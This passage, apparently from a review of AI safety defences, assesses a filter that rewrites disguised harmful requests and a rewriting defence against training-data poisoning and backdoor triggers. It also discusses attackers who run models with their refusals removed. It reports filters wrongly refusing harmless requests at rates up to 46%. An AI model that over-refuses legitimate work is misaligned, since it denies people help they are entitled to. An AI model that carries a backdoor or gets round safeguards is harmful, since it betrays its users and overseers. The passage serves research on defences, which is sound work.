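Wang and colleagues disguised 300 harmful requests using three published methods and sent them to two models. With SRD-GUARD, an average of 91.44% of the requests failed against a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed, and all of them failed against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has its own safety training. Without the rewriting step, the failure rates fell to 50.66% and 64.52%. SRD-GUARD wrongly refused 8% and 12% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 46% and 38% for a rival method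 that analyses the user's intention.

However, the filter's performance seems sensitive to its settings. Adding a fifth scoring model cut the success rate against one of the attacks from 85% to 66% and raised wrongful refusals from 8% to 32%. The researchers apparently chose five rewrites and four scorers using the same test that produced their main results, which would make those results look somewhat better than they should. They also didn't test the filter against attackers who know about it and adapt to it. The filter also takes a lot of computation, since every request needs 6 × 4 = 24 risk scores before the main model runs.

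Requests to rewrite news may have no disguise to remove. A request to change "3 May" to "3 June", for example, is already as direct as it can be, so all six versions would get similarly low scores and the filter would pass the request on.

### Cleaning the data that models learn from

An attacker can also tamper with a model's training data by planting harmful examples in it, an attack known as data poisoning. Some of these examples contain a trigger phrase, so that the trained model misbehaves only when the phrase appears. Researchers call this a backdoor.

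*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, May 2026) uses rewriting as a defence, with one model rewriting every training example to remove anything harmful before the main model learns from it. In the open-book version, the program first retrieves the three most similar examples from a collection of harmless text and shows them to the rewriter as a guide. The closed-book version gives the rewriter no examples.

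Halloran and Bhatt argue from Bayes' rule that the open-book version must be safer. They treat the rewriter as being in either a benign state, *B*, or a malicious one, *M*. Let *c* be what the rewriter sees in the closed-book version and *b* the retrieved examples. Then:

P(*B* | *c*, *b*) / P(*M* | *c*, *b*) = [P(*b* | *B*) / P(*b* | *M*)] × [P(*B* | *c*) / P(*M* | *c*)]

Harmless examples should be more likely in the benign state, so the first ratio on the right is greater than 1 and the odds of the benign state rise. If the odds were 3 to 2 without the examples and that ratio is 2, they become 3 to 1, and the probability goes from 60% to 75%. The gain in harmless rewrites is then:

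[P(harmless | *B*) − P(harmless | *M*)] × [P(*B* | *c*, *b*) − P(*B* | *c*)]

If the rewriter produces harmless text 95% of the time in the benign state and 20% in the malicious one, the gain is 0.75 × 0.15, or about 11 percentage points.

Halloran and Bhatt call this a guarantee, which is too strong. They assume that the ratio exceeds 1, but this depends on how a particular rewriter responds to examples, and nothing in the proof rules out a rewriter that ignores them. The last step also has a gap, because the proof assumes only that P(harmless | *B*) is at least as large as P(harmless | *M*), and if the two are equal, the gain is zero. The argument explains why open-book rewriting is likely to help, but the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

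Those are fairly encouraging. Across five backdoor attacks and four small models, the attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time without a defence, 40.2% with closed-book rewriting and 30.7% with open-book rewriting. The difference was larger for poisoning without triggers. Averaged over the four models, the share of harmful requests answered on a standard test was:

| Training data | Harmful requests answered |
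|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 13.1% |
| Poisoned | 69.1% |
| Poisoned, closed-book rewriting | 59.8% |
| Poisoned, open-book rewriting | 31.1% |

Even the best defence left the models more than twice as likely to answer a harmful request as they were originally. It took little extra time, raising the total running time in one experiment from 4.68 to 6.48 minutes. On average, it didn't reduce the models' scores on seven tests of ordinary ability.

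The experiments covered harmful instructions and broken refusals, but not false news. If a training example falsely says the library reopens on 3 June, a rewriter has no sign in the text that it is harmful, and a collection of harmless examples is unlikely to include the library's real notice.

### Which attackers these defences reach

Safety training and filters work only while whoever runs the model keeps them in place. Commercial chatbots have both. On a rented open-weight model, the hosting company chooses which filters to install. CopyCop's operators probably run modified models on their own servers, with neither safeguard. SRD-GUARD protected a Llama model without refusals because the researchers had put the filter in front of it, and a propagandist has no reason to do the same.

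How much this matters depends on whether the attacker needs a strong model. The harmful tasks in DECOMPBENCH were too hard for a weak model without refusals, so the refusals of stronger models were an obstacle. Rewriting a news report is much easier, and Llama 3, released in 2024, was apparently good enough for CopyCop. Better safety training at the leading companies will therefore probably hinder hackers more than it hinders propagandists with their own servers.

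Restricting models without refusals would also deprive defenders of a useful tool. Halloran and Bhatt cleaned poisoned data by rewriting it with an open-weight model whose refusals had been removed, presumably because a safety-trained model might have declined to handle the material.
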